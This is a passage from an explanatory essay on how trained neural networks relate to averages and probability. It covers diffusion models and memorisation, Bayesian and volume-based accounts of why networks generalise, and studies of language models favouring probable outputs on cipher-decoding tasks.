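So far the model has had no information about the day it is predicting. Suppose there was a storm warning only on the days with 4 and 10 millimetres of rain. Minimising squared error then gives a prediction of 7 millimetres after a warning and 1/3 otherwise, and the total squared error drops from 72 to less than 19. Each prediction is still a mean, but of fewer and more similar days. If the context were detailed enough to pick out a single day, the mean would be that day's rainfall.

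Context makes an even bigger difference in text, where it can make a continuation that is rare overall the probable one. In McBride's *Hamlet* example, 90% of texts named Shakespeare as the author and 10% named Marlowe. Suppose there are 1,000 such texts, and 80 of them come from a society that champions Marlowe's claim. Suppose also that 76 of those 80 name Marlowe. A model that matches the data then gives Marlowe a probability of 10% without any context, but 95% when the preceding words show that the writer is a member of the society.

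Training favours using this information because doing so lowers the loss. The average loss on the author's name is 0.33 if the model always predicts the overall shares, and 0.13 if it takes account of who is writing.

For a language model, the answer to Steyerl's question, "Whose mean?", thus changes with every prompt.

### Learned probabilities and drawn outputs

As with Marlowe's name, how often an outcome appears depends on the decoding settings as well as the learned probabilities. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power of 1/*T* and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The rainfall model would produce a dry day 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 57% at 0.5 and 32% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of dry days approaches 100%, which is equivalent to always choosing the most probable outcome.

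Choosing the most probable output gives odd results when the output has many parts. Hanada's coin, which came up heads 17 times in 20 tosses, gives heads an estimated probability of 0.85. The most probable sequence of 20 tosses is then all heads, with a probability of about 0.04. Any particular sequence with 17 heads is about 180 times less probable, but there are 1,140 such sequences, and together they come up nearly a quarter of the time. For 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is still all heads, but it would come up only about once in 11 million attempts.

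A program that always took the top choice would thus write heads every time, which is far more uniform than what the coin usually produces. That sequence wouldn't be an average either, since the coin averages 17 heads in 20 flips. If the same program sampled at a temperature of 1, it would reproduce the coin's variety exactly, with the same learned probability of 0.85. So when a chatbot's answers all sound alike, the cause may be the decoding, later training or the probabilities learned during pretraining, and we can only find out which by measuring.

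### Image generators that estimate averages

Diffusion models, which include most well-known image generators, are the hardest case for the view that training doesn't find averages, because their usual loss is a squared error. The network learns to predict the noise in a picture. *The geometry of diffusion guidance* (2023) explains that subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean picture. The loss amounts to the squared difference between this estimate and the original, summed over the pixels.

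By the derivation above, the best estimate is a mean. Many clean pictures could lie under the same noise, and the network should output their average, weighted by how probable each is. NVIDIA calls this a "blurry average" in an explanation for developers. Older programs that tried to sharpen photographs in a single step produced the same kind of blur. *Inversion by Direct Iteration* (2023) attributes it to regression to the mean, which gets worse as the number of sharp pictures that fit the same damaged one increases. *Grokking Diffusion Models* (2022) notes that the average waveform of all music is close to silence, and that the average of all photographs of a brown dog in a park would be a smear even if every dog wore a pink leash.

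A diffusion model avoids the blur by moving the noisy picture slightly towards its first estimate, which is an average, instead of outputting that estimate. The result has slightly less noise, and the model makes a new estimate from it. NVIDIA's example program keeps 98% of the current picture, mixes in 2% of the estimate, and repeats this 256 times.

A picture with a single pixel is enough to show the procedure. Let black be −1 and white be +1, with both equally common in the training data, so the overall mean is 0, a mid-grey. The program starts with noise of standard deviation 4, and the first random value is 3. To keep the table short, each step here mixes equal parts of the current value and the estimate, which halves the noise.

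| Noise level | Current value | Probability that the pixel is white | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At high noise, a value of 3 is only weak evidence for white, so the average of the two possibilities is a slightly light grey. A program that jumped straight to this estimate would output grey. *The paradox of diffusion distillation* describes this as landing in the centroid of the plausible pictures. But each small step makes white more probable, which moves the next average closer to white. By the end, white is the only possibility left, so the average is white. If the starting value had been −3, every sign in the table would be reversed and the pixel would have ended up black.

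The noisy picture is the context here, as the storm warning was in the rainfall example, and it becomes more specific as the noise falls. The variety comes from the starting noise, since half of all starting values lead to white and half to black. Galton, by contrast, made his composites by averaging finished photographs in one step.

*Perspectives on diffusion* (2023) explains why the program needs only an average at each step. When the steps are small enough, the possible results of the next one are well approximated by a bell curve, even if the distribution of possible finished pictures is very complicated. The amount of noise fixes the curve's width, so only its mean is left to predict. The post describes it as somewhat surprising that the small errors don't build up over so many steps.

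Diffusion models sample from a distribution, which is not quite the same as searching for its modes, the target that *Grokking Diffusion Models* concludes is better than the mean. If 70% of the training pixels were white and the rest black, a search for the mode would always end at white, while an accurate diffusion model with small steps would still output black 30% of the time.

### A perfect score would mean copying

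The pixel in the example could hardly have ended anywhere but at one of the two values in the training data. The same is true of whole images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the fact that a network minimising its loss perfectly on a finite collection of images could only reproduce images from that collection.

This follows from the formula for the best possible estimate. The estimate is a weighted average of the training images, where an image at distance *d* from the noisy picture gets a weight proportional to *e*^(−*d*²/(2σ²)) and σ is the noise level. (This leaves out a rescaling that many versions use.) Suppose the squared distances to two training images are 100 and 110. At a noise level of 10, their weights are nearly equal, at 1.05 to 1. At a noise level of 1 the ratio is 148 to 1, and at 0.5 it is almost 500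 million to 1. As the noise disappears, the nearest training image gets all the weight, and the picture moves even closer to it.

"Perfectly" here means with the lowest possible loss on the training images. A network with the lowest possible loss on all the world's pictures, including those not yet taken, would generate new ones. No one can train on that collection, so a network can generate new images only if something keeps it from reaching the lowest possible loss on the images it is trained on. The same applies to language models, because most long passages occur only once, and a model that recites the training text has the lowest log loss on it.

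Kamb and Ganguli looked for the obstacle in convolutional networks, a common design for images that applies the same small set of weights at every position. This design imposes two limits: locality, where the output at a pixel depends only on its surroundings, and translation equivariance, where shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. They then worked out the best estimate a network can make under these limits. With equivariance alone, the network could generate training images and shifted copies of them. With locality alone, each part of a new picture could come from a different training image, but only from the same position. With both, any small training patch can appear anywhere, which produces a mosaic of patches that match their neighbours.

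In their simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white one, and the network computes each pixel from the 3 by 3 window around it. Every generated pixel is then black or white, and the only rule is that it must match the majority in its window. Neither training image contains stripes, but vertical stripes two pixels wide obey the rule, because six of the nine pixels in each window match the centre one. The number of images that obey the rule grows exponentially with image size. Uniform grey, the average of the two training images, does not obey it.

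Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on small networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing, tiny photographs and celebrity faces. They gave the formula and the trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures using *r*², which is 1 for a perfect match. The median *r*² for the two kinds of network they tested was between 0.89 and 0.96 in their detailed results, while their abstract reports 0.94 to 0.96 for the best model on each dataset. The theory does not predict the size of the window, so they had to measure it in the trained networks. It does explain a well-known flaw of image generators. In the late steps the window is less than about five pixels wide, so the two sides of a garment take shape independently, and both the formula and the networks produced trousers with three legs.

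This is strong evidence against the claim that these networks output averages, but it gives little reason to treat novelty as a sign of understanding. The networks recombined pieces without keeping track of how many legs trousers have. Larger image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. On a network with attention, the formula's agreement fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies. The network often turned the mosaic into a recognisable object, and the theory does not explain how.

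### What keeps real networks from copying

Other researchers agree that a perfect minimiser would copy its training images, but they explain differently why trained networks don't. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, point out that transformers also generate new images, although nothing in their design restricts them to using nearby pixels. They compared a transformer with a convolutional network trained on the same small photographs and found that each output pixel depended on the input in much the same way in both. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, which makes them useful for predicting one another. They then added a faint letter W in a random colour to every training image. A convolutional network trained on these images learned to use pixels all along the W, however far apart they were.

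They also compared several formulas for predicting a trained network's pictures. One was a linear filter, which uses only the average image and the covariances (how strongly each pair of pixels varies together).

| Predictor of the trained network's output | *r*², small photographs | *r*², faces |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that only copies | −0.55 | 0.40 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Linear filter | 0.41 | 0.82 |
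| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Second network with a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula did much worse on the photographs here than in their own tests, so its accuracy does not carry over to every network of the same general type. The linear filter's results give critics some support. Averages and covariances account for a good deal of what the face generator does, perhaps because all the faces are centred and the same size. They account for much less on varied photographs, and in both cases a second trained network predicts what the generator does far better than any formula.

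In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) prove that a network restricted to linear functions generates a bell-shaped distribution that matches only the mean and covariance of its training data. They built one dataset with two clusters of points and another with three, gave both the same mean and covariance, and got the same output from each. It is therefore fair to say that training a linear network finds a central tendency and the spread around it, but nonlinear networks can capture more.

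Levine and Weiss also trained several versions of a convolutional network on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four rounds of shrinking mostly copied training images, and one with two rounds produced distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, the parallel sets of features that the network computes, made the faces blurry. Data statistics alone cannot explain these differences, because the data never changed, and neither can locality alone, because the blurry version had the same window as the standard one. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute because the experiment varies one thing at a time, but with only 1,000 images it is weaker evidence about generators trained on billions.

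Whether a diffusion model copies its training images also depends on how long it is trained. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces and checked at intervals how many of the generated pictures were near-copies. With a network of four million weights, good pictures appeared after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 training images, the network therefore produces pictures that are both good and new between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and a larger training set extends this period.

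The delay remained when every step used the whole training set. All the networks had then seen each of their images equally often, so repetition does not explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues think that gradient descent first learns the smooth, broad features of the best estimate, and only much later the fine detail that distinguishes individual training images. On their account, a network of a given size never copies its training images, however long it trains, if the training set is too large for its weights to represent that detail.

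## In what sense is a trained network a locally probable model?

A large network can usually fit the same training data with many different settings of its weights, and some of these settings do much better than others on new cases. If they all have equally low loss, the loss can't explain why training ends at one rather than another. A common suggestion is that training finds a model that is probable given the data, or at least more probable than similar models. How accurate this is depends on what "probable" means and which other models are compared.

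### Probable data and probable models

Minimising log loss finds the weights that make the data most probable, which need not be the weights that are most probable given the data. In Hanada's example, a shopkeeper takes a coin from the till, tosses it 20 times and gets 17 heads. The likelihood is greatest if the coin's probability of heads is 0.85. But suppose only one coin in 10,000 has this bias and the rest are fair. If 10,000 such coins were each tossed 20 times, about eleven fair coins would give 17 heads, while the biased coin would do so with probability 0.24. A coin that gives 17 heads therefore has only about a 2% chance of being the biased one.

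Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. The probability that a network has certain weights and that certain data occur is P(weights) × P(data given weights). It is also P(data) × P(weights given data). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(data) gives

P(weights given data) = P(data given weights) × P(weights) / P(data)

The left side is the posterior. The right side contains the likelihood, the prior, and a number that is the same for all weights. Taking negative logarithms of both sides shows that the weights with the highest posterior minimise the total log loss minus the logarithm of the prior. If the prior is the same everywhere, these weights also have the greatest likelihood.

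Developers often add to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which has the same effect as a prior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) uses a Gaussian prior, a bell curve centred on zero. Its density at a weight *w* is proportional to *e*^(−*cw*²/2), where a larger *c* means a narrower curve. The negative logarithm of this density is *cw*²/2 plus a constant, and *cw*²/2 is the penalty on that weight. Minimising the penalised loss therefore finds the peak of the posterior.

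The one-weight network from the start, with input 3 and right answer 10, has no error at *w* = 3.33. With a penalty of *w*², the total to minimise is (10 − 3*w*)² + *w*², which is lowest at *w* = 3. There the squared error is 1 and the penalty 9, for a total of 10, compared with 11.1 at 3.33. With 100 copies of the same example and the same penalty, the best weight is back at 3.33 to two decimal places. The prior has less influence when there are more data. (AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, so the match with a Gaussian prior is only approximate there.)

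### Local minima and saddle points

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so at best it finds weights that are better than those nearby. If a loss is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, any local minimum is the lowest point overall. The loss of a network with several layers is not convex, so a local minimum may not be the lowest point.

A network with two weights in a row is enough to show this. It multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the right answer for an input of 1 is 1, so the loss is (*ab* − 1)². The loss is 0 when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but it is 1 halfway between, where both weights are 0. The gradient is also zero there, but the point is a saddle point rather than a minimum, because raising both weights lowers the loss while raising one and lowering the other increases it.

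A run that starts exactly at the saddle point never moves. If both weights start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, the loss is still 0.99 after 10 steps, but it falls to 0.75 after 20 and 0.007 after 30. Someone who stopped at step 10 might conclude that the network was stuck in a local minimum.

A landscape with hills and valleys makes traps seem more common than they are, because it has only two horizontal directions, while networks have thousands or billions. A point is a local minimum only if the loss rises in every direction. Suppose that at a point with zero gradient, the loss were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others. One such point in four would be a minimum with two directions, and about one in 10³⁰ with 100 directions. Real directions are not independent, so these figures only illustrate why a way down usually exists. *An Unconstrained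 Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) mentions work showing that some non-convex losses have no bad local minima and no saddle points without a clear way down. This doesn't hold for every network, and small ones do get stuck.

Smith and Le started from a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the images in standard collections. The networks still learned to reproduce every label, although the labels contained no pattern that could help with new images. Networks can therefore reach a low loss fairly easily even when the solution is useless. This raises the question of why the same networks find useful solutions when the labels are correct.

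### Peaks and volumes

The posterior's peak is a poor candidate for "the most probable model". Weights vary continuously, so each exact setting has probability zero, and only a region of settings can have positive probability. The position of the peak also depends on how the weights are parameterised.

In the coin example, suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable before the tosses. After 17 heads in 20, the posterior density peaks at 0.85. Many models use the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability itself, and on that scale the same posterior peaks at a value that corresponds to a probability of 0.82. The peak moves because the change of scale stretches some parts of the line more than others, which lowers the density more in those parts. The change does not affect the probability of any given range. On both scales, the probability that the bias lies between 0.7 and 0.95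 is about 0.90.

For a network, what matters is the posterior probability of the whole bowl around a minimum, which depends on how low the loss is and how wide the bowl is. Smith and Le approximate the bowl by a parabola, whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of its curvature. If two minima have the same penalised loss but one has 100 times the curvature of the other in a single direction, the flatter bowl is ten times as probable. If this holds in 20 directions, the factor is 10²⁰. Smith and Le call the width term the Occam factor, because the weights in a wide bowl don't need to be set as precisely.

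Curvature alone is misleading, though. In the two-weight network, *a* = *b* = 1 and *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1 give exactly the same outputs, but the greatest curvature is 4 at the first and 200 at the second. Smith and Le reply that anyone who rescales the weights must also rescale the prior, and then the probability of the bowl stays the same. They add in a footnote that rescaling can still change their parabola approximation.

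They tested the idea on a linear classifier with 785 parameters, trained on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With a weak penalty, it fitted random labels perfectly, just as large networks do. Using only the training images, they then compared the classifier's total posterior volume with that of a model that gave each label a probability of one half. This simpler model was more probable at every strength of penalty when the labels were random. With correct labels, the classifier was exponentially more probable over a range of penalties, and its loss on new images was lowest in the same range. Posterior volume could therefore distinguish the classifier trained on correct labels from the one trained on random labels, which training accuracy could not do. However, they could not calculate this volume for a deep network.

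### How the amount of data changes the answer

The parabola approximation fails for many networks because some directions are completely flat. In the two-weight example, every point on the curve *ab* = 1 has zero loss. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles such cases by measuring how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. beren's forum post *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* measures such volumes, and a reader's comment on it describes their rate of change as central to the theory.

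With one weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the weights with a loss below 0.0001 form an interval of width 0.02. If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval is 0.2 wide. In general, the volume of weights with a loss below a small tolerance ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴. An ordinary model with *d* weights and no flat directions has λ = *d*/2, so a network with a million weights and λ = 10 is about as flexible, in this respect, as an ordinary model with 20 weights. This is why the forum post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* claims that networks with more weights than data are not really oversized.

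With *n* training examples, an extra loss of about 1/*n* per example makes little difference to the likelihood. The volume of acceptable weights is then proportional to *n*^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log *n*. Adding the total loss on the data gives Watanabe's approximation for the free energy of a region of weights:

free energy = *nL* + λ log *n*

Here *L* is the average loss at the best point in the region. Free energy is the negative logarithm of the region's posterior probability, plus a constant shared by all regions, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

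Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.012 and λ = 10. A fits slightly better, but B is surrounded by a much larger volume of parameter settings that fit almost as well as it does.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 355 | 81 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,315 | B |
| 250,000 | 3,121 | 3,124 | A, barely |
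| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,138 | A |

A's advantage in loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, at 0.002 for each, while B's advantage in volume grows only with the logarithm. They balance where 0.002*n* = 40 log *n*, at about 248,500 examples. With 1,000 examples, B is more probable by a factor of *e*²⁷⁴, although A has both the greater likelihood and the lower loss. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, so nobody should take that factor literally.)

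The calculation doesn't explain how training would move from B to A. A training run might reach A early, or stay near B even after A has become far more probable. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that trained networks do make such switches. It treats learning as writing a message in two parts, one describing the model and the other describing the data with the model's help. A more complex model shortens the whole message only if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own extra length. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks trained on increasing amounts of data moved from simple to complex features in the same order as the best possible compressor. Marty and colleagues also point out that more data can help by ruling out a simple shortcut, but can do harm by making it worthwhile to learn a complex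 cue that is unreliable elsewhere.

### What random weights compute

So far we have assumed that simple solutions occupy more volume. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, checked this by drawing random weights without training. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two middle layers of 40 units each, and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions.

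Some of these functions came up repeatedly in ten billion random draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all were equally probable. A curve fitted to the observed frequencies gives the most common function a probability of about one in 89. By extending this curve to all functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that their probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of that size can cover only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation. The frequent functions were all simple in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten the list of their 128 outputs.

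Intuitively, this is because the output is always "yes" if the last number the network adds is large enough, whatever most of the other weights are, while a function without any pattern requires many weights to have particular values at once. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference to the result. But the preference for simplicity only helps when the target function is simple, and the trained network generalised badly when the target was complex.

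To apply results about random weights to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that gradient descent picks almost uniformly from the weights with zero training error. They found fairly close agreement with this assumption for two variants of gradient descent on their small network, though ordinary gradient descent never reached zero error on the task. They called the evidence promising but said the question needed much more work.

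In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption on a larger scale. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of the training data at each step.) They trained a network a million times from different random starting weights to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images each time. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images and treated every distinct list of 100 labels as a separate function. They then drew a million functions from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution of functions computed by random weights that fit the training data.

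Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible lists of labels, 913 turned up with both methods, and these accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the preference for good solutions is mostly present in the network before training, and that the optimiser makes only a secondary difference.

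The agreement is less surprising than the 10³⁰ possible lists of labels make it seem. Any two methods that get 98% of the images right must agree on most of the labels, and only 166,751 of the lists contain three errors or fewer. Mingard and colleagues found that the network is far more likely to misclassify some images than others, so the two methods may tend to misclassify the same ones. Still, the two methods gave the common functions similar probabilities, usually within a factor of ten, which equal accuracy alone would not guarantee.

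Mingard and colleagues explain why gradient descent and Bayesian sampling tend to find the same functions. The chance that Bayesian sampling picks a function depends on its volume, meaning how many settings of the weights compute it, while the chance that gradient descent finds it depends on how many starting points lead to it. If functions differ in volume by many orders of magnitude, the most starting points will probably lead to the function with the largest volume. When the differences are smaller, the match should weaken. It did in their small experiments, where gradient descent resembled Bayesian sampling only when the data were clean. After they randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions common to both methods still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian draws but only 24.3% of the training runs, and the test error was 13.4% for gradient descent and 5.8% for Bayesian sampling.

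### Architecture or optimiser

If volume explains most of what networks learn, other ways of finding weights that fit the training data should work about as well as gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with a method they call guess-and-check, which draws random weights until they classify every training example correctly. With few training examples, the resulting networks did about as well on new cases as those trained by gradient descent. They also got comparable results with another search method that uses no gradients.

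Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the result depended on the starting weights. They produced 2,000 small image networks with each method, using only 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

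The reason is the size of the starting weights. Large weights give very confident predictions, so once all 16 images are on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, the log loss and its gradient are close to zero. Training then practically stops, even if some images are very close to the boundary. Guess-and-check is unaffected, because multiplying the weights of a layer by a constant doesn't change which class gets the higher score. Peleg and Hein also used gradient descent to further train networks that guess-and-check had found, and almost all of them improved.

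Both the architecture and gradient descent contribute to generalisation. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on new images, and random weights that fit 16 examples give about 83%, so the architecture contributes a good deal. Gradient descent then removes more than three quarters of the remaining errors, which is hard to call secondary. Networks that generalise as well as the trained ones must occupy a small part of the volume that fits the data, since random draws seldom produce them.

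Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Making it wider improved the results of gradient descent but left those of guess-and-check roughly unchanged, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and gradient descent either worse or no better. They attribute this to the architecture but do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful. Nobody can run the experiment with plentiful data, because a function that labels images at random fits 16 of them once in 65,536 attempts and 32 of them once in 4.3 billion.

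The architecture's contribution also depends on its details. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the results of Chiang and colleagues hold up with squared error instead of log loss, but disappear with a network designed to have no preference for simple functions. The cause is therefore how the network turns weights into functions, which makes "loss landscapes" a slightly misleading name for it. But the optimiser can matter too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learn simpler mappings faster in most settings, but that one kind of image network learned them more slowly than complex ones when it was trained with Adam, an optimiser related to AdamW. The same network learned the simpler mappings first when it was trained with ordinary gradient descent.

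Experiments with random weights are limited to tiny training sets, so the newest argument for the architecture is a proof. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data, and suppose that a much smaller network could also explain the data. An enormous number of weight settings give the large network the same outputs as the small one, for instance those that leave most of its units unused. These settings take up so much volume that a random draw will probably generalise well. If the small network has width *w* and depth *d*, and the large one has width *W* and depth *D*, the error on *n* training examples' worth of data is at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. For *w* = 10, *d* = 3, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights.

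Nobody could carry out such a draw in practice, and Madhow and Wang don't claim that gradient descent imitates it. They show that good generalisation doesn't require a clever optimiser, but not whether a clever one would do better. Their guarantee also weakens quickly when some labels are wrong. If the share of wrong labels is fixed, the upper bound on the error approaches roughly that share times the width. For 1% wrong labels and a width of 1,000, this is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

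### The effect of noise and step size

The way gradient descent moves also affects which weights it finds, partly because the batches are random. Smith and Le trained a network with 800 middle units on 1,000 images and found that batches of 30 gave better accuracy on new images than using all 1,000 at every step. They suggest that the noise moves the weights out of narrow bowls, while the gradient moves them towards deep ones. On their analysis, the strength of the noise is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the batch size. As this predicts, the best batch size grew in proportion to the step size over two orders of magnitude.

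If the noise had the right strength and were equal in all directions, a long enough run would sample from the posterior and land in each bowl with probability proportional to its volume. This is only an analogy for real training, because the noise from real batches differs between directions and changes during training. In a further test, penalising large weights greatly reduced the advantage of small batches.

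The other source is the step size, which matters even without noise. Near a minimum with curvature *h*, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − step size × *h*. The distance shrinks only if the curvature is less than 2 divided by the step size. In the one-weight network at the start, the curvature was 18, so the largest stable step size was 0.11, and the step size of 0.2 overshot.

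In the two-weight network, the greatest curvature at a minimum is 2(*a*² + *b*²), and training with a step size of 0.1 can settle only at minima where this is at most 20. Suppose training starts at *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.26, beside a minimum with a curvature of 32. The loss starts at only 0.0016, but each step overshoots by more than the one before, and after seven steps the loss is 33. The next step happens to land near a different minimum, and the weights settle at about *a* = 0.73 and *b* = 1.38, where the curvature is 4.8. With a step size of 0.05, the weights would have settled at the sharp minimum.

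With infinitely small steps, the difference *a*² − *b*² would never change, so the starting weights would determine the final ones. Each finite step multiplies this difference by 1 − 4 × (step size)² × loss. If the overshooting is moderate, this factor is between 0 and 1 on both sides of the minimum, so the oscillation makes the two weights more equal in size and lowers the curvature. Once the curvature is below the limit, the oscillation dies out.

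Similarly, when large networks are trained on the whole training set at each step, the greatest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches the stability limit. It then stays close to the limit while the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability, and Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning. A central flow is a smooth path that describes how the weights move when the oscillations are averaged out. It follows the gradient of the loss, with an added push towards lower curvature that is just strong enough to keep the weights at the limit. The step size therefore acts as a penalty on sharp solutions, even though the loss contains no such term.

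Flatter solutions may not be better. In the two-weight example, all the minima compute the same function, so the push towards flatter ones does not change the trained network's outputs. Peleg and Hein describe the connection between flatness and generalisation as unclear.

### How far the description holds

"Locally probable" describes a trained network fairly well if it means that the network's weights lie in a large region that fits the data and that gradient descent could reach from its starting point. The experiments support this for small networks and clean data. They don't show that gradient descent reaches regions in proportion to their posterior probability, and the comparisons by Peleg and Hein and the test with random labels show cases where it doesn't. The description fits large language models less well, because developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling,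 so the weights may not be at a minimum.

The probability also depends on a prior, which comes from the architecture, the starting weights and any penalty. No one chose this prior to describe the world, and a different architecture would make different functions probable. A low free energy therefore means that a solution is simple for a particular kind of network, which is a weaker claim than that it is a simple explanation.

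Smith and Le explain that a strict Bayesian predicts by averaging over all possible settings of the weights, counting each according to its posterior probability. Ordinary training keeps a single setting, so it leaves out this averaging. Any probability a model has belongs to its weights, not its outputs, so a probable model can still favour an answer that is rare overall, as with Marlowe's name.

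## Do trained models' outputs drift towards the typical?

A model that matched its data exactly would produce rare outputs as often as they occur in the data, so testing whether outputs drift towards the typical requires a baseline. When a question has one right answer, that answer is the baseline, however odd it looks. The natural baseline for stories and jokes is what people write, but few studies make that comparison.

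### Accuracy on improbable answers

The cipher rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "the" becomes "gur". The same mechanical steps decode any sentence, whether or not it is an ordinary one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models would still decode probable sentences more accurately, because the models were first trained to predict text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences correctly when the original was highly probable English and 13% when it was improbable. The encoded versions were about equally improbable in both groups, so the difference in accuracy came from the probability of the decoded sentences.

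McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but unlikely one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct, altered one. With a shift of 10 places, which is much rarer on the internet, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous saying or the start of Hamlet's soliloquy, unrelated to the input.

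These errors make sense if the model combines an unreliable reading of the letters with an estimate of which words are likely in English. Suppose it estimates that "own" is 10,000 times as probable as "owl" after "a bridge of their", and its reading of the letters favours "owl" by 100 to 1. Overall, "own" is still 100 times as probable, just as the coin from the till was probably fair despite its 17 heads. If the letters favoured "owl" by a million to one, "owl" would be 100 times as probable. The estimates of which words are likely therefore matter most on tasks that a model does badly. They also help it correct typing errors, which people often want.

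Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Alphabetical sorting is about 150 times as common in a large sample of web text. For numbers, ascending and descending sorting are about equally common in the sample, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, found that its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 was much more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but its gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's 38. o1 also tended to use more reasoning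 tokens when the answer was improbable. Its improvement over GPT-4 was greater on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, while GPT-4's accuracy was 3%, though differences between common and rare tasks reappeared on harder examples.

Nobody seems to have published the same cipher test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the current size of the effect is unknown. Related tests suggest it persists. *CipherBank* (2025) found that all the models it tested often got names wrong when decrypting two of its ciphers. This is consistent with the effect, because names are hard to guess from context, but the benchmark did not sort its answers by probability. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved decoding by having a model work out explicit instructions first, and the gains were larger for uncommon shifts, but the newest models it tested were from about the same generation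 as o3-mini.

The most recent evidence comes from probability puzzles. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight leading models, which averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. That gap alone proves little, since counterintuitive exercises are harder for people too. Stronger evidence is that performance dropped by over 20% when they replaced the well-known wording of a puzzle with a disguised version. The change in wording would not affect a model that worked only from the structure of the problem.

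McCoy and colleagues plausibly attribute these effects to next-word prediction, but they tested finished chatbots, not the same models straight after pretraining. For tasks like ciphers, they suggest letting the model run a program, since the accuracy of a program that shifts letters doesn't depend on how likely the text is in English.

### Sameness in open-ended answers

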